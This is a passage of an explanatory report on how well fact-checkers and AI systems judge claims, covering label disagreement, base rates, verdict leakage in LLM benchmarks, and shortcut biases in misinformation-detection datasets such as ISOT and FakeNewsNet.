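Markowitz and colleagues tried to test the charge of bias by repeating their comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days. PolitiFact had rated only 11 of his statements Half True or worse, and six of those also appeared in the *Post*'s list. The sample is tiny, and overlap is the wrong test for bias because two organisations with the same bias would also agree closely.

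A better test compares fact-checkers with people outside the profession. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had 1,128 Americans rate the headlines and opening sentences of 207 news articles. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers from left and right agreed with those of three professional fact-checkers about as closely as the professionals agreed with one another. That makes a strong partisan slant in the professionals' ratings less likely. But Facebook's software picked the articles, so the study doesn't show whether fact-checkers choose claims fairly. A politician's tally of False ratings is therefore a poor measure of honesty until someone compares the claims fact-checkers checked with those they passed over.

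### Why fact-checkers rarely publish "true"

The way fact-checkers choose claims also affects how often they publish each verdict. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 claims that 39 organisations had checked in English between 1995 and 2025. Wack and Warren took the 115,952 rated true, partially true, false or misleading, and found that only 8.0% were rated true. Adding those rated Mostly True raises the share to 11%. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share of true verdicts was 1.1%.

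In the same study, published in October 2026, Wack and Warren looked at posts that readers chose to check. People on X can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether it is true. Of 19,042 posts that Grok rated true or false in January and February 2026, it rated 51.4% true.

Fact-checkers look for claims that seem wrong and might do damage, whereas Grok answers whatever users ask, so the difference in their verdicts does not mean that fact-checkers are too harsh or Grok too lenient. Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no, shows the effect of selection, since 73.7% of its checks came out true. Neither collection is a random sample of what people post, so neither 8.0% nor 51.4% can be used to estimate how much of social media is true.

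The fact-checkers' percentage also counts partially true and misleading claims in its total, while Grok's excludes its mixed answers. Including those answers lowers Grok's share of "true" verdicts to about 41%. Grok's answers may also be wrong. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity's Sonar model. Among the claims Sonar could resolve, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

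Professional fact-checkers have good reasons to spend their limited time on claims that are probably false. As a result, someone who doubts a true post will seldom find a fact-check confirming it, and developers who train detectors on fact-checkers' archives have very few true claims to use. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) describes one collection of about 13,000 fact-checked claims in which 95% carry the training label "misinformation", a skew that can also make accuracy scores misleadingly high.

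### The ground truth problem

When developers turn a fact-check into a training label, they keep the rating and usually discard the article that justified it. Aïmeur and colleagues use the term "ground truth problem" for the difficulty of finding labels that deserve to be treated as correct. They draw on Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), who studied AI in medical diagnosis, where a tool can also learn an expert's conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

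A detector trained on the Snopes archive would learn that the Carson claim is true, and one trained on PolitiFact's would learn that it is false. Neither label records that the two fact-checkers disagreed only about the word "anyone". Labels also don't record the dates of the evidence. For most of 2020, Western media widely dismissed the idea that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, and early in 2021 fact-checkers changed their position. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount that, during the controversy, Facebook's software wrongly marked an article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation. When a fact-checker corrects a verdict on a web page, the copies that developers have already downloaded keep the old verdict.

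Given the agreement figures, this is probably not a serious problem for clear falsehoods. Another organisation would nearly always have reached the same verdict, so a detector trained on these labels at least learns judgements that fact-checkers broadly share.

Fact-checkers agree less about statements in the middle of the scale, and developers often make the problem worse by reducing every rating to "true" or "false". Poynter's recount of Lim's draft gives a rough idea of the effect. With both scales cut in half, PolitiFact and the *Post* gave opposite verdicts on 15 of 71 statements. A detector that reproduced PolitiFact's verdicts perfectly would therefore have scored only 79% against the *Post*'s. The figure would surely be higher for internet hoaxes, since candidates' statements are unusually ambiguous. Still, a developer who reports 90% accuracy on political claims may simply have built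 a detector that imitates one organisation's rating habits.

Developers can leave out the middle ratings, but then the detector never learns from the claims on which people most need help. They can also ask several experts to rate each claim and then resolve any disagreements. In *NewsBench*, the most senior experts decided the disputed cases, which gives each claim a single label but leaves no record of the dispute. Keeping every expert's rating would at least let a detector learn which claims are contentious.

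Even if fact-checkers agreed completely, their labels would not include the reasoning behind them. Ten fact-checkers could all rate the Millbrook post False after reading the laboratory report, but a detector trained on the post and its label would still receive only a calm sentence about a school, marked "false".

For the great majority of claims, the ground truth is a single organisation's verdict. Altuncu and colleagues found 113,762 different claims in their collection, of which only 2,977, fewer than 3%, had been checked by more than one organisation. Their software matched claims strictly, so it will have missed some pairs.

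## How accurate is software when measured against fact-checkers?

In recent tests, the software's accuracy ranged from very poor to excellent, depending largely on whether it could look up the fact-checkers' own articles. On posts that fact-checkers rated afresh, AI assistants agreed with them a little less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Even a high score can mislead, because most of the claims in some of these tests are false, while most posts on a platform are probably true.

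### Predicting PolitiFact's ratings

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (November 2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested how well 15 models could predict PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims. The models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, dated from mid-2024 to early 2025. They had to pick one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "not enough information", which is much harder than choosing between true and false.

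In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, standard models working from memory had a macro F1 between about 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o, which later did best, started at 0.27. Models that reason at length before answering scored about 0.06 higher on average, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did slightly worse than its standard version.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to roughly 0.77. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search moderate, which is an odd description of a score that nearly tripled, but they were also counting Google's models, which did worse with search switched on. Those models hardly seem to have used it, since only 14 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers contained a link. GPT-4o's improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, where it could read the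 rating it was supposed to predict.

The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries closest to the claim. GPT-4o scored 0.90 with nine summaries. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models can match evidence to the right rating when given good information.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets, and for 98% of claims the matching summary was among the six closest. A model could score well by finding the summary about the claim and copying its rating, although even copying takes some ability, since Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, gained only 0.26. Snopes and *The Washington Post* agree with PolitiFact only about two-thirds of the time. F1 is not quite comparable with that figure, but software that matches PolitiFact more closely than other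 fact-checkers do has probably been given PolitiFact's answer.

To test whether the models could check a claim themselves, the researchers would have had to remove the verdicts from the summaries and leave only the facts.

### Grok and Perplexity on fresh ratings

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, avoided part of this problem by hiring professional fact-checkers to rate posts for the study, so their ratings were not online for a model to find. They studied replies that Grok and Perplexity gave to X users between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time.

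In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, most of the gap had disappeared. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. These figures are probably a better guide than 0.90 to what happens when someone asks about a post and there is no verdict to copy. A score also needs a human comparison, because no software can agree with both fact-checkers when they disagree about a post.

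Developers can bypass the Grok bot on X and send requests directly to the underlying models. These versions agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the bot did. Their agreement rate was not statistically significantly different from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with one another, although with 100 posts a gap of several points could easily go undetected. A score therefore applies to a particular version and set-up, and someone who reads that "Grok" matches professionals may be using a version that doesn't.

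The two bots also often disagreed with each other. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. For 13.6% of these posts, one bot's rating was "true" and the other's was "false".

### Comparisons that are harder to interpret

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues, *JMIR Infodemiology*, 2026) compared four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 with university students. GPT-4 Turbo classified 67.2% of posts correctly, and a panel of 18 students classified 70.1% correctly. The researchers conclude that the students outperformed the model, but each student rated only 60 posts, so the gap amounts to about two posts. The researchers also chose the 18 from 25 recruits partly because their answers matched the answer key, which would have raised the panel's score.

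More awkwardly, they state that 88% of the posts were misinformation. Somebody who answered "misinformation" every time would then have beaten both the model and the students. The precision and recall figures for the models fit a different mix, 44 false posts out of 61, but the same lazy strategy would still have scored 72.1%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 72.1% for GPT-4 Turbo too, which would put it ahead of the students and level with no judgement at all.)

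In *Disability misinformation on Facebook*, Prazak, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, o1 and a commercial tool called Originality.ai on 1,407 posts from 20 Facebook groups and pages. Misinformation of this kind can do harm. For example, a wrong post about how to apply for Medicaid can leave someone without a service they need. The researchers checked posts against government websites and academic articles, then compared the share of each group's posts they had judged false with the share each tool called false. There was no significant difference for GPT-4o and o1, but Originality.ai did much worse.

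A tool can flag the correct share of posts as false while flagging the wrong posts. If 15 of a group's 100 posts are false and a tool flags 15 of the others, the shares match but every flag is wrong. Prazak and colleagues don't report how often the tools were right about individual posts, so their results can't show that either model checks disability information accurately.

*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' ratings of whole websites, based on the text of 2,302 news homepages, with those of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess news sites. Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 405B agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also called 33% of the reliable sites unreliable. As with fact-checkers' ratings, the middle of the scale was the hardest to classify. Of the sites that a second rating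 service considered moderately credible, GPT-4o mini classed 75% as unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them about evenly between reliable and unreliable.

Some of these disagreements may come from missing information. For example, NewsGuard considers whether a site corrects its errors, which a homepage may not show. The published version of the research used six models, whose ratings resembled the experts' but relied on associations between words, according to Sapienza University's *The illusion of judgement in Large Language Models*. Loru and colleagues had asked their models for the keywords behind each rating, and "sensationalism" and "conspiracy" were common for unreliable sites. The keywords are some evidence of how the models reached their ratings, but a model's explanation may not reflect what produced the rating. A rating of a publisher is also not a verdict on a claim, since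 a reliable newspaper can print something false.

### What tests of newer models cover

Most of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and tests of newer ones tend to cover only part of a fact-checker's job. Newer models are fairly good at judging whether evidence supports a claim. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (April 2026) compared three models with two human annotators, who each judged about 100 claims. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with them 90.2% and 95.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 82.4% and 94.1%, and Grok 4.1 Fast 80.4% and 90.1%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement, which two careful people might also disagree about.

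Models can still make errors when they have the right document. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard published by the company Vectara on October 22, 2026, in which the latest OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI models had hallucination rates from 6.5% to 19.2%. A hallucination here is a statement that the source given to the model does not support. These are not error rates for fact-checking, because writing about a source is a different task from judging a claim. But a model that writes an explanation for its verdict has to do both.

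*Beyond Verdicts* (August 2026) compared the reasoning of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B with that of human fact-checkers on scientific claims. Only 19.0% of GPT-5's pieces of reasoning and 11.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's matched the humans'. Three LLM judges found most of the rest acceptable, so the models may often have reasoned differently but legitimately. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher share of acceptable reasoning than GPT-5 but still predicted verdicts poorly, which suggests that plausible reasoning is weak evidence that a verdict is right. All three models also recognised most of ten recent false claims as incorrect, but the test included no true claims, so it cannot distinguish a good checker from a model that rejects everything.

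### How 95% precision can become 9%

The same difficulty affects a much larger test of a 2026 model. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, first posted in August, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini, without web search, to estimate how misleading 2.57 million posts on X were. The model gave each post a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted posts scoring above 0.86 as misleading.

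To validate the model, researchers ran it on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had checked between September 2022 and July 2024. PolitiFact had rated 1,958 of them False or Mostly False and 201 True or Mostly True. The model flagged 92.3% of the false group, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of the true group.

The table applies those two rates to the PolitiFact claims and to an invented stream of 10,000 posts, 5% of them false.

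| | PolitiFact claims | Invented stream |
|---|---|---|
| False items | 1,958 | 500 |
| True items | 201 | 9,500 |
| False items flagged | 1,807 | 462 |
| True items flagged | 96 | 4,541 |
| Precision | 95% | 9% |

On the PolitiFact claims, 95% of the flags are correct, but in the stream, about ten out of eleven flags are on true posts. The model's error rates are the same in both cases, and only the base rate, the share of items that are false, differs.

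Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. GPT-5.4 mini classified 88.6% of the PolitiFact claims correctly, but answering "false" every time would have scored 90.7%. Chuai and colleagues also tested the full GPT-5.4 with its own threshold, and it flagged 90.8% of the false group and passed 65.7% of the true group. Its overall accuracy works out to 88.5%, almost the same as the smaller model's, although it wrongly flagged about a third of the true claims instead of nearly half. In the invented stream, the full model's precision would be about 12%.

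The real share of correct flags should be higher than 9%, because the true claims that PolitiFact decides to check are harder to judge than ordinary true posts. Somebody has usually doubted those claims, while many posts are about subjects like lunch or football. Chuai and colleagues' scores support this. GPT-5.4 mini gave claims that PolitiFact had rated True an average of 0.66, but gave posts on X without a matching note from other users an average of only 0.47. It is hard to say how much higher the real share is. For even half of the flags in the stream to be correct, the share of true posts that the model flags would have to fall from 48% to under 5%.

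Chuai and colleagues chose the threshold using the same PolitiFact claims on which they reported the results, which tends to overstate a detector's accuracy. On 200 posts labelled by student assistants, GPT-5.4 mini had a macro F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the older GPT-4.1, so a newer model is not necessarily better at this task, at least in its smaller version. Chuai and colleagues use the scores only to compare groups of posts and don't treat a flagged post as proven misinformation. That is a sensible limit, because an error rate that is tolerable for comparing averages would be unacceptable for putting warning labels on individual people's posts.

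Some researchers balance their test sets so that a model can't score well by giving the same answer every time. Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, aimed for 200 PolitiFact claims at each of the six ratings, but found only 165 rated True in almost four years. Balancing makes the score more informative about the model, but the test still doesn't match the mix of claims on a platform, so anyone who wants to know the precision on a platform has to recalculate it with a realistic base rate.

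### What an accuracy score leaves out

Software's biggest advantages are speed and coverage. Grok typically answers within seconds, while a professional check can take hours or days. In a 10% sample of requests from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren recovered 30,390 of Grok's answers about posts that were still online, which implies roughly 300,000 such answers in two months. Altuncu and colleagues' archive holds 118,112 checks from thirty years. A mediocre verdict may be more useful than none, provided the reader can tell how much to trust it.

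Grok's answers were often difficult to check. Only 30.4% named a source or gave a link, according to Wack and Warren. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. A correct verdict with no source gets the same accuracy score as a fact-check that readers can retrace, but only the fact-check lets them find mistakes.

Cost also affects which software people use. Chuai and colleagues had millions of posts to score, so they chose GPT-5.4 mini over the full model, which discriminated better. Qazi (2025) found that smaller models tended to be more confident than larger ones despite being less accurate. Organisations with little money typically use smaller models, so they may get more mistakes and less warning of them.

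DeVerna and colleagues acknowledge that most of their claims were older than the test, and that models may do worse on breaking news. Lu and Setiawan's results also suggest this, because pages published after a claim accounted for much of the benefit of searching. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes X users turning to Grok for checks in June 2025, while AI-generated footage of fake strikes and recycled war videos were spreading. Fact-checkers also struggle in the first hours, but they can wait or give a verdict of "unproven".

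Fact-checkers can also find evidence that nobody has published. A fact-checker could telephone the laboratory that tested Millbrook's water, but the systems in these tests worked from memory, from documents that researchers supplied or from the web. An AI agent could presumably email the laboratory, but it would get no credit for doing so on a test built from old claims with published answers.

### When fact-checkers write the answer key

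Several of these tests use PolitiFact's ratings as the correct answers, so software cannot outscore PolitiFact. Suppose fact-checkers rate 100 claims as true or false and get ten wrong. Software that rated all 100 correctly would score 90%, while software that matched the fact-checkers' ratings, including the ten mistakes, would score 100%. Nobody knows how many mistakes PolitiFact makes, so nobody can tell how many of a model's apparent errors are really corrections. The problem was minor when models scored 0.3, because they were obviously wrong far more often than the fact-checkers. It becomes serious as scores approach the rate at which fact-checkers agree with one another.

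Comparing a model with several fact-checkers, as Renault and colleagues did, can show that it disagrees with them no more than they disagree with each other. It can't show who is right when they differ. Having a second model check the first doesn't settle that either. Perplexity's Sonar supported most of the Grok verdicts that Wack and Warren gave it, but two models that read the same mistaken article can both repeat its error.

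A better test would score both software and fact-checkers against records that settle claims later, such as a laboratory report, a court filing or next month's employment figures. Both would give their verdicts before the record came out, with the same deadline and the option to abstain. For Millbrook, researchers could ask for verdicts on the sober post before the county released its results. Neither side could copy an unpublished answer, and a model would get credit for being right when the fact-checkers were wrong.

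The claims should include a random sample of ordinary posts, so that precision reflects a realistic base rate. The researchers should record the cost and time of each verdict. If the software did nearly as well in ten seconds as a fact-checker did in two days, a platform and a newspaper might reasonably reach different conclusions about whether to use it.

Many disputes can't be settled by waiting for a record, such as whether larger office budgets make a claim about lawmakers' pay False or only Mostly False. In such cases, researchers could show independent judges the software's verdict and the fact-checkers' verdict with the evidence for each, hide who or what produced them, and ask which is better supported. The result would still depend on human judgement, but the fact-checkers' rating would no longer be correct by definition.

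## How does biased training data change a verdict?

A detector trained on labelled examples can learn any pattern that separates the "true" examples from the "false" ones, including patterns that come only from how the examples were collected. If most of the false examples came from a handful of websites, the detector may learn to recognise those websites. It will then flag accurate articles that resemble the ones on those sites and pass false articles that don't. RoBERTa probably relied on shortcuts like this in Leite and colleagues' tests.

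### How bias gets from the data into the verdict

Checking articles one by one is slow, so many developers use source-level labels, which apply a publisher's rating to everything it publishes. Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give the example of a September 2018 Daily Mail report that Roy Moore, a failed US Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was sound and very similar to the BBC's report that day. But Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates publishers, gave the Daily Mail a low score for factual reporting, so the article is labelled "unreliable". A detector trained on enough of these examples learns to identify the Daily Mail rather than inaccurate reporting.

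Source-level labels do carry some information. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) read 157 articles from a mix of publishers and judged 30 probably not credible. Of those 30, 26 came from publishers labelled "unreliable". However, they judged each article on whether it broke journalistic norms, so they could have missed a calmly written falsehood.

The problem is worst when every true example comes from one publisher. ISOT, one of the most widely used collections, pairs 21,417 true articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from websites that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the word "Reuters" in 99.2% of the true articles and 0.04% of the false ones. A detector could score almost perfectly by searching for that word, but it would then flag accurate reports from other publishers as false.

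Bias also comes from which falsehoods people collect. Fact-checkers' archives contain mostly popular or blatant falsehoods, so developers must find true examples elsewhere. FakeNewsNet, another common collection, took many of its false examples from GossipCop, a now-defunct site that checked celebrity rumours. When Zhou and colleagues trained a simple word-counting classifier on its headlines, the words that counted most heavily towards "unreliable" included "Brad", "Pitt" and "Jenner". Such a classifier would be more likely to label a true headline unreliable if it mentioned Brad Pitt. A falsehood that nobody noticed, such as the sober post about Millbrook, would never enter the collection.

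Developers can add their own bias when they convert ratings into labels. In *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*, Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023) describe a project that counted "half true" as misinformation. Verma prepared the LIAR collection in the conventional way, counting PolitiFact's "Half True" as true. A claim with the same rating can therefore be labelled false in one detector's training data and true in another's.

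When true and false training examples differ in topic or tone, a detector can use those differences as shortcuts for judging what is false. Wan and colleagues used software to sort items from 16 collections by topic and tone. In their sample from the Tianchi collection, 29 of the 32 items about health were misinformation, so a detector could learn to associate health news with misinformation and flag a hospital's accurate advice. In AntiVax, a collection of posts about COVID-19 vaccines, 239 of the 295 posts with a negative tone were misinformation, so a detector could also flag someone's complaint about a real side effect.

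Even length can decide the verdict. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, describes a collection of Urdu news in which false articles averaged 117 words and true ones 35, probably because many of the true ones were brief agency dispatches. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on this collection and then ran it on another. Half of the new articles were false, and the true and false ones were of similar length, at around 165 words. The detector called 99.7% of them false. By the standards of its training data, nearly everything in the new collection was suspiciously long. (The new collection also had more cricket and film news, so length may not be the whole explanation.)

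Finally, training data gets old. Aïmeur and colleagues warn that a detector can become ineffective within months, partly because people who write false news change their tactics to avoid detection. Labels also go out of date, as the early fact-checks on the origin of COVID-19 did.

### Why a random split hides the problem

Developers usually pick the test examples at random from the same collection as the training examples. If an unreliable website contributed 1,000 articles, a random split might put 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set. A detector that has learned to recognise the website's writing will get those 200 right without assessing any of their claims, and the developer will see an excellent score.

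Zhou and colleagues measured this effect with RoBERTa on a collection that labeled each article with its publisher's rating. On a random split, RoBERTa classified about 96.9% of the test articles correctly. When the researchers tested it on publishers left out of training, average accuracy fell to 80.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on which publishers were left out, ranging from under 60% to over 90% across five such splits. RoBERTa did best on publishers that resembled those with the same label in the training set.

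A further test used the random split again but shuffled the labels among the publishers, so the labels no longer reflected reliability. The only way to do well was to memorise which publisher had which arbitrary label. RoBERTa still scored 95.0%. This doesn't prove that the original 96.9% came entirely from recognising publishers, but it could have, and a developer can't tell from a random split.

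A random split fails to expose other shortcuts for the same reason. The long false articles and short true ones in Haroon's Urdu collection, where XLM-RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.93, would have appeared in both the training and test sets. Duplicates make the problem worse. Verma found that in a random split of ISOT, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

### Reversing the shortcut

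Wan and colleagues tested what happens when an indicator stops matching falsehood. They left real texts unchanged but chose the training examples so that one tone always went with "false" and the opposite tone with "true". They reversed this pairing in the test set. For comparison, they trained the same detector on a random sample of the same size. They repeated this with topic, with subjective or neutral style, and with perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text's wording is to a language model.

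The table shows some June 2025 results for DeBERTa, a language model similar to RoBERTa. The counts are calculated from the published percentages and test set sizes.

| Collection and indicator | Test items | Right after random training | Right with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pheme, tone | 29 | 26 (89.7%) | 9 (31.0%) |
| Tianchi, topic | 57 | 46 (80.7%) | 20 (35.1%) |
| Gossipcop, perplexity | 43 | 34 (79.1%) | 11 (25.6%) |
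| Kaggle2, tone | 44 | 44 (100%) | 44 (100%) |
| Gossipcop, tone | 21 | 10 (47.6%) | 12 (57.1%) |
| COCO, style | 2 | 1 (50.0%) | 2 (100%) |

A score of 31.0% is worse than guessing, which means that DeBERTa had learned to use tone as a clue and tone was now misleading it. Accuracy fell in about three quarters of the 64 comparisons. In the others it stayed the same or rose, possibly because those collections offered other clues that still worked. Kaggle2 may be an example, since DeBERTa got every item right whether or not tone was misleading.

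Many of these figures are based on very few items. The improvement on COCO is one extra correct answer out of two. The fall on Pheme is large enough to take seriously, but DeBERTa had only 130 training posts from that dataset, and Wan and colleagues report the best of five runs.

The link between tone and falsehood was also much stronger than in Pheme itself. In the full sample, 151 of the negative posts were false and 144 were true, so a detector trained on Pheme in the ordinary way would be unlikely to rely on negativity. The experiment shows how readily a detector learns a shortcut when its training data contains one. Each real collection has to be checked for such shortcuts, and AntiVax clearly has one.

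In the same study, detectors trained on labelled examples also did far worse on rewritten texts. The accuracy of two LLMs without this training changed little, but they were not very accurate to begin with.

### New publishers, topics and dates

Verhoeven and colleagues built a much larger test from 4.2 million articles that 488 publishers published between 2017 and 2022. They trained DeBERTa-v3 on some of the articles and tested it on others that differed from the training articles in one respect. They scored the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result.

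| What was new in the test | Familiar articles | New articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| An event (COVID-19) | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Years | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Even the random split produced a mediocre score here. With hundreds of publishers on both sides, no single house style gives the answer away, which makes the near-perfect scores on ISOT look even less believable. (The labels were still ratings of publishers, so some of DeBERTa-v3's apparent errors may have been correct judgements about individual articles.)

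Most of the evidence goes against the warning about ageing data, although the drop for new years seems to support it. Detectors trained on 2022 articles did just as well on articles from 2019. The poor results came mainly from 2017, and Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that the 2017 part of the collection was simply different. Zhou and colleagues found no clear decline over the twelve months after their training data. On ISOT, Verma's detector performed only slightly worse when it was trained on older articles and tested on later ones.

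A detector that recognises publishers will keep scoring well for years as long as the test contains the same publishers, because their writing habits change slowly. Verma draws this conclusion about ISOT. It probably also applies to the COVID-19 result, since established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they wrote about everything else. None of these tests covers a new website making a new claim.

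Verma also tested the effect of changing the topic, by training a simple word-based detector on political news and testing it on Reuters world news mixed with false articles from other subject categories. Precision fell from 99% to 70%, so three in ten flagged articles were genuine. Much of this drop occurred because false articles made up only 12% of this test, compared with 46% of the original. Verma corrected for that difference and found that F1 had fallen only from 0.99 to 0.94. DistilBERT, a neural model with far more capacity, had done better on the random split, but its F1 fell to 0.69 even with the same correction, apparently because it had learned the shortcut more thoroughly.

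Verma also ran the ISOT detectors on LIAR's political statements, which average 18 words. None of the detectors did better than always giving the most common answer. Statements this short are a hard test for software trained on full articles. But people mostly post short statements, and a detector that had learned to assess truth should have kept some of its ability.

A model's accuracy also depends on who wrote the text. *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, a 2026 thesis from the University of Ottawa, argues that many social media collections contain so much material from news organisations that they hide how poorly models do on ordinary people's posts. It found that language models generally did better on posts written by news organisations than on those written by users, though the margin varied with the subject and the training approach. A parent's post about Millbrook would belong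 to the user-written group, on which the models generally did worse.

### Is AI only a mirror?

Aïmeur and colleagues conclude from problems like these that "AI is not a fact-checker, it is a mirror". They argue that a model calculates what is likely given its training data and has no independent access to the facts. A "fake" label means that the story fits a pattern the model's developers supplied, and that pattern carries any biases and omissions in the data.

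One test of the argument is to change the facts and keep the wording. If the laboratory had found no lead at Millbrook, the sober post would be true, but the logistic detector described earlier would still give it a score of 0.10 because nothing it measures would have changed. Zhou and colleagues instead changed the labels and left the articles alone, and RoBERTa's verdicts followed the labels. The argument is therefore very strong for detectors that work from wording. Better data could remove some false patterns, but no amount of it would let the detector determine whether the water contained lead.

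A system with retrieval can pass the same test. If the county published the laboratory's report, the system could change its verdict on the sober post without being retrained. The documents it retrieves often determine its verdict, so its training data alone doesn't fully explain the result.

Bias can still get in through the search results. FakeCheckRAG excludes results from 1,044 listed websites, which amounts to labeling each site as a whole. If one of those websites were the only one to report the lead at Millbrook, its report would never reach the model. Search engines also rank pages by rules that outsiders can't inspect. A school's reassuring newsletter could rank above a local reporter's story, and a system that uses only the top ten results might miss the story. Both problems follow from how such systems work, but we can't tell from their designs how often either one changes a verdict.

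More direct evidence about the model's own training comes from 2025 tests in which Verhoeven and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and DeepSeek Reasoner to judge articles without retrieval. The models' written reasoning often referred to the reputations of publishers and people mentioned in the text. The models scored 0.46 and 0.52 on a sample where the specially trained detector scored 0.41, so this background knowledge may well have helped. But the correct answers were ratings of publishers, so the test rewarded knowledge of reputations. A model that relies on reputations could discount a true report because of who published it, even when given good evidence for it.

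### Remedies and what they cost

Labelling articles individually would have kept the Daily Mail's report on the lawsuit out of the "unreliable" examples, but it produces much smaller collections. The BuzzFeed journalists whose work Potthast and colleagues used had checked 1,627 articles, compared with Verhoeven and colleagues' 4.2 million. Who chooses the articles also matters. FakeNewsNet labels articles individually, yet a classifier trained on it still learned to associate celebrities' names with false news. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest training first on a large collection with source-level labels, then on a small one with careful labels, which sounds sensible, but they did not test it.

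Masking removes names and other giveaways before training, but it had very little effect on ISOT. Verma deleted every mention of Reuters and all the duplicates, and the F1 of a simple classifier fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most telling words lowered it only to 0.926. Reuters articles use "said" and name weekdays, while the flagged websites mention videos and credit Getty for their pictures. These differences in house style run through the whole text, so removing a short list of words doesn't eliminate them.

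Masking seems to have worked better in the collection with 488 publishers. After Verhoeven and colleagues masked links and publishers' references to themselves, a model trained to name the publisher scored only 0.18, though picking one publisher out of hundreds is also much harder than separating Reuters from everything else. The drawback of masking is that names often make a claim checkable. Qwen3-14B recognised far fewer true claims after Lu and Setiawan hid the names.

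Rebalancing means adding examples of whichever kind is scarce. The project that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe had good reason to try it, since 95% of its claims were misinformation, but the team decided against adding articles from trusted news sources. Those articles would have come from a different kind of source, so the detector could have learned to tell the added material from the original instead of true from false. ISOT shows that this worry was well founded. The team kept the imbalance and reported separate F1 scores for the true and false claims, which is more honest but leaves the detector with few true examples to learn from.

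Adding publishers may be more useful than adding articles. In one experiment, Verhoeven and colleagues kept only the most prolific publisher in each category. The training set still had hundreds of thousands of articles, but the gap between familiar and new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5.

Augmentation adds or substitutes altered versions of the training texts, so that a shortcut no longer matches the label. Wan and colleagues had an LLM turn each text into a plain factual summary, both before training and before the detector gave its verdict. In tests where tone was misleading, this raised DeBERTa's average accuracy from 19.2% to 45.4%, still slightly worse than random guessing. In another set of tests, which contained no strong shortcut, summaries lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 69.5%. Summaries can also omit important details. If the LLM shortened the sensational post to "Parents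 learned of lead in a school's water", the summary would leave out the allegation that the school had kept quiet for five months. Using an LLM to process every post also costs money.

Testing a detector on unseen publishers can stop a developer from releasing a bad one, although it doesn't fix the detector. Holding back later dates is also worthwhile, but the results from ISOT suggest that a test on new dates alone would miss the main fault. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' project kept whole events out of training, which made its test considerably harder. Scores on such tests are lower and less stable. Accuracy ranged from under 60% to over 90% depending on which publishers Zhou and colleagues held back, so one such test is not enough. A developer who publishes the average of several will look worse than a rival who used a random split.

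Two quicker checks can come first. Verma trained a classifier on ISOT's subject tags alone, without any article text, and it classified every article correctly because the true and false articles had no tags in common. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing a large model with a simple word counter. On Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts, the word counter scored 86.9% and the published language model 86.4%. When a word counter does as well as a language model, the labels probably correlate with word choice, and a high score is weak evidence that either one can recognise a falsehood.

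## Whose content is more likely to be wrongly flagged?

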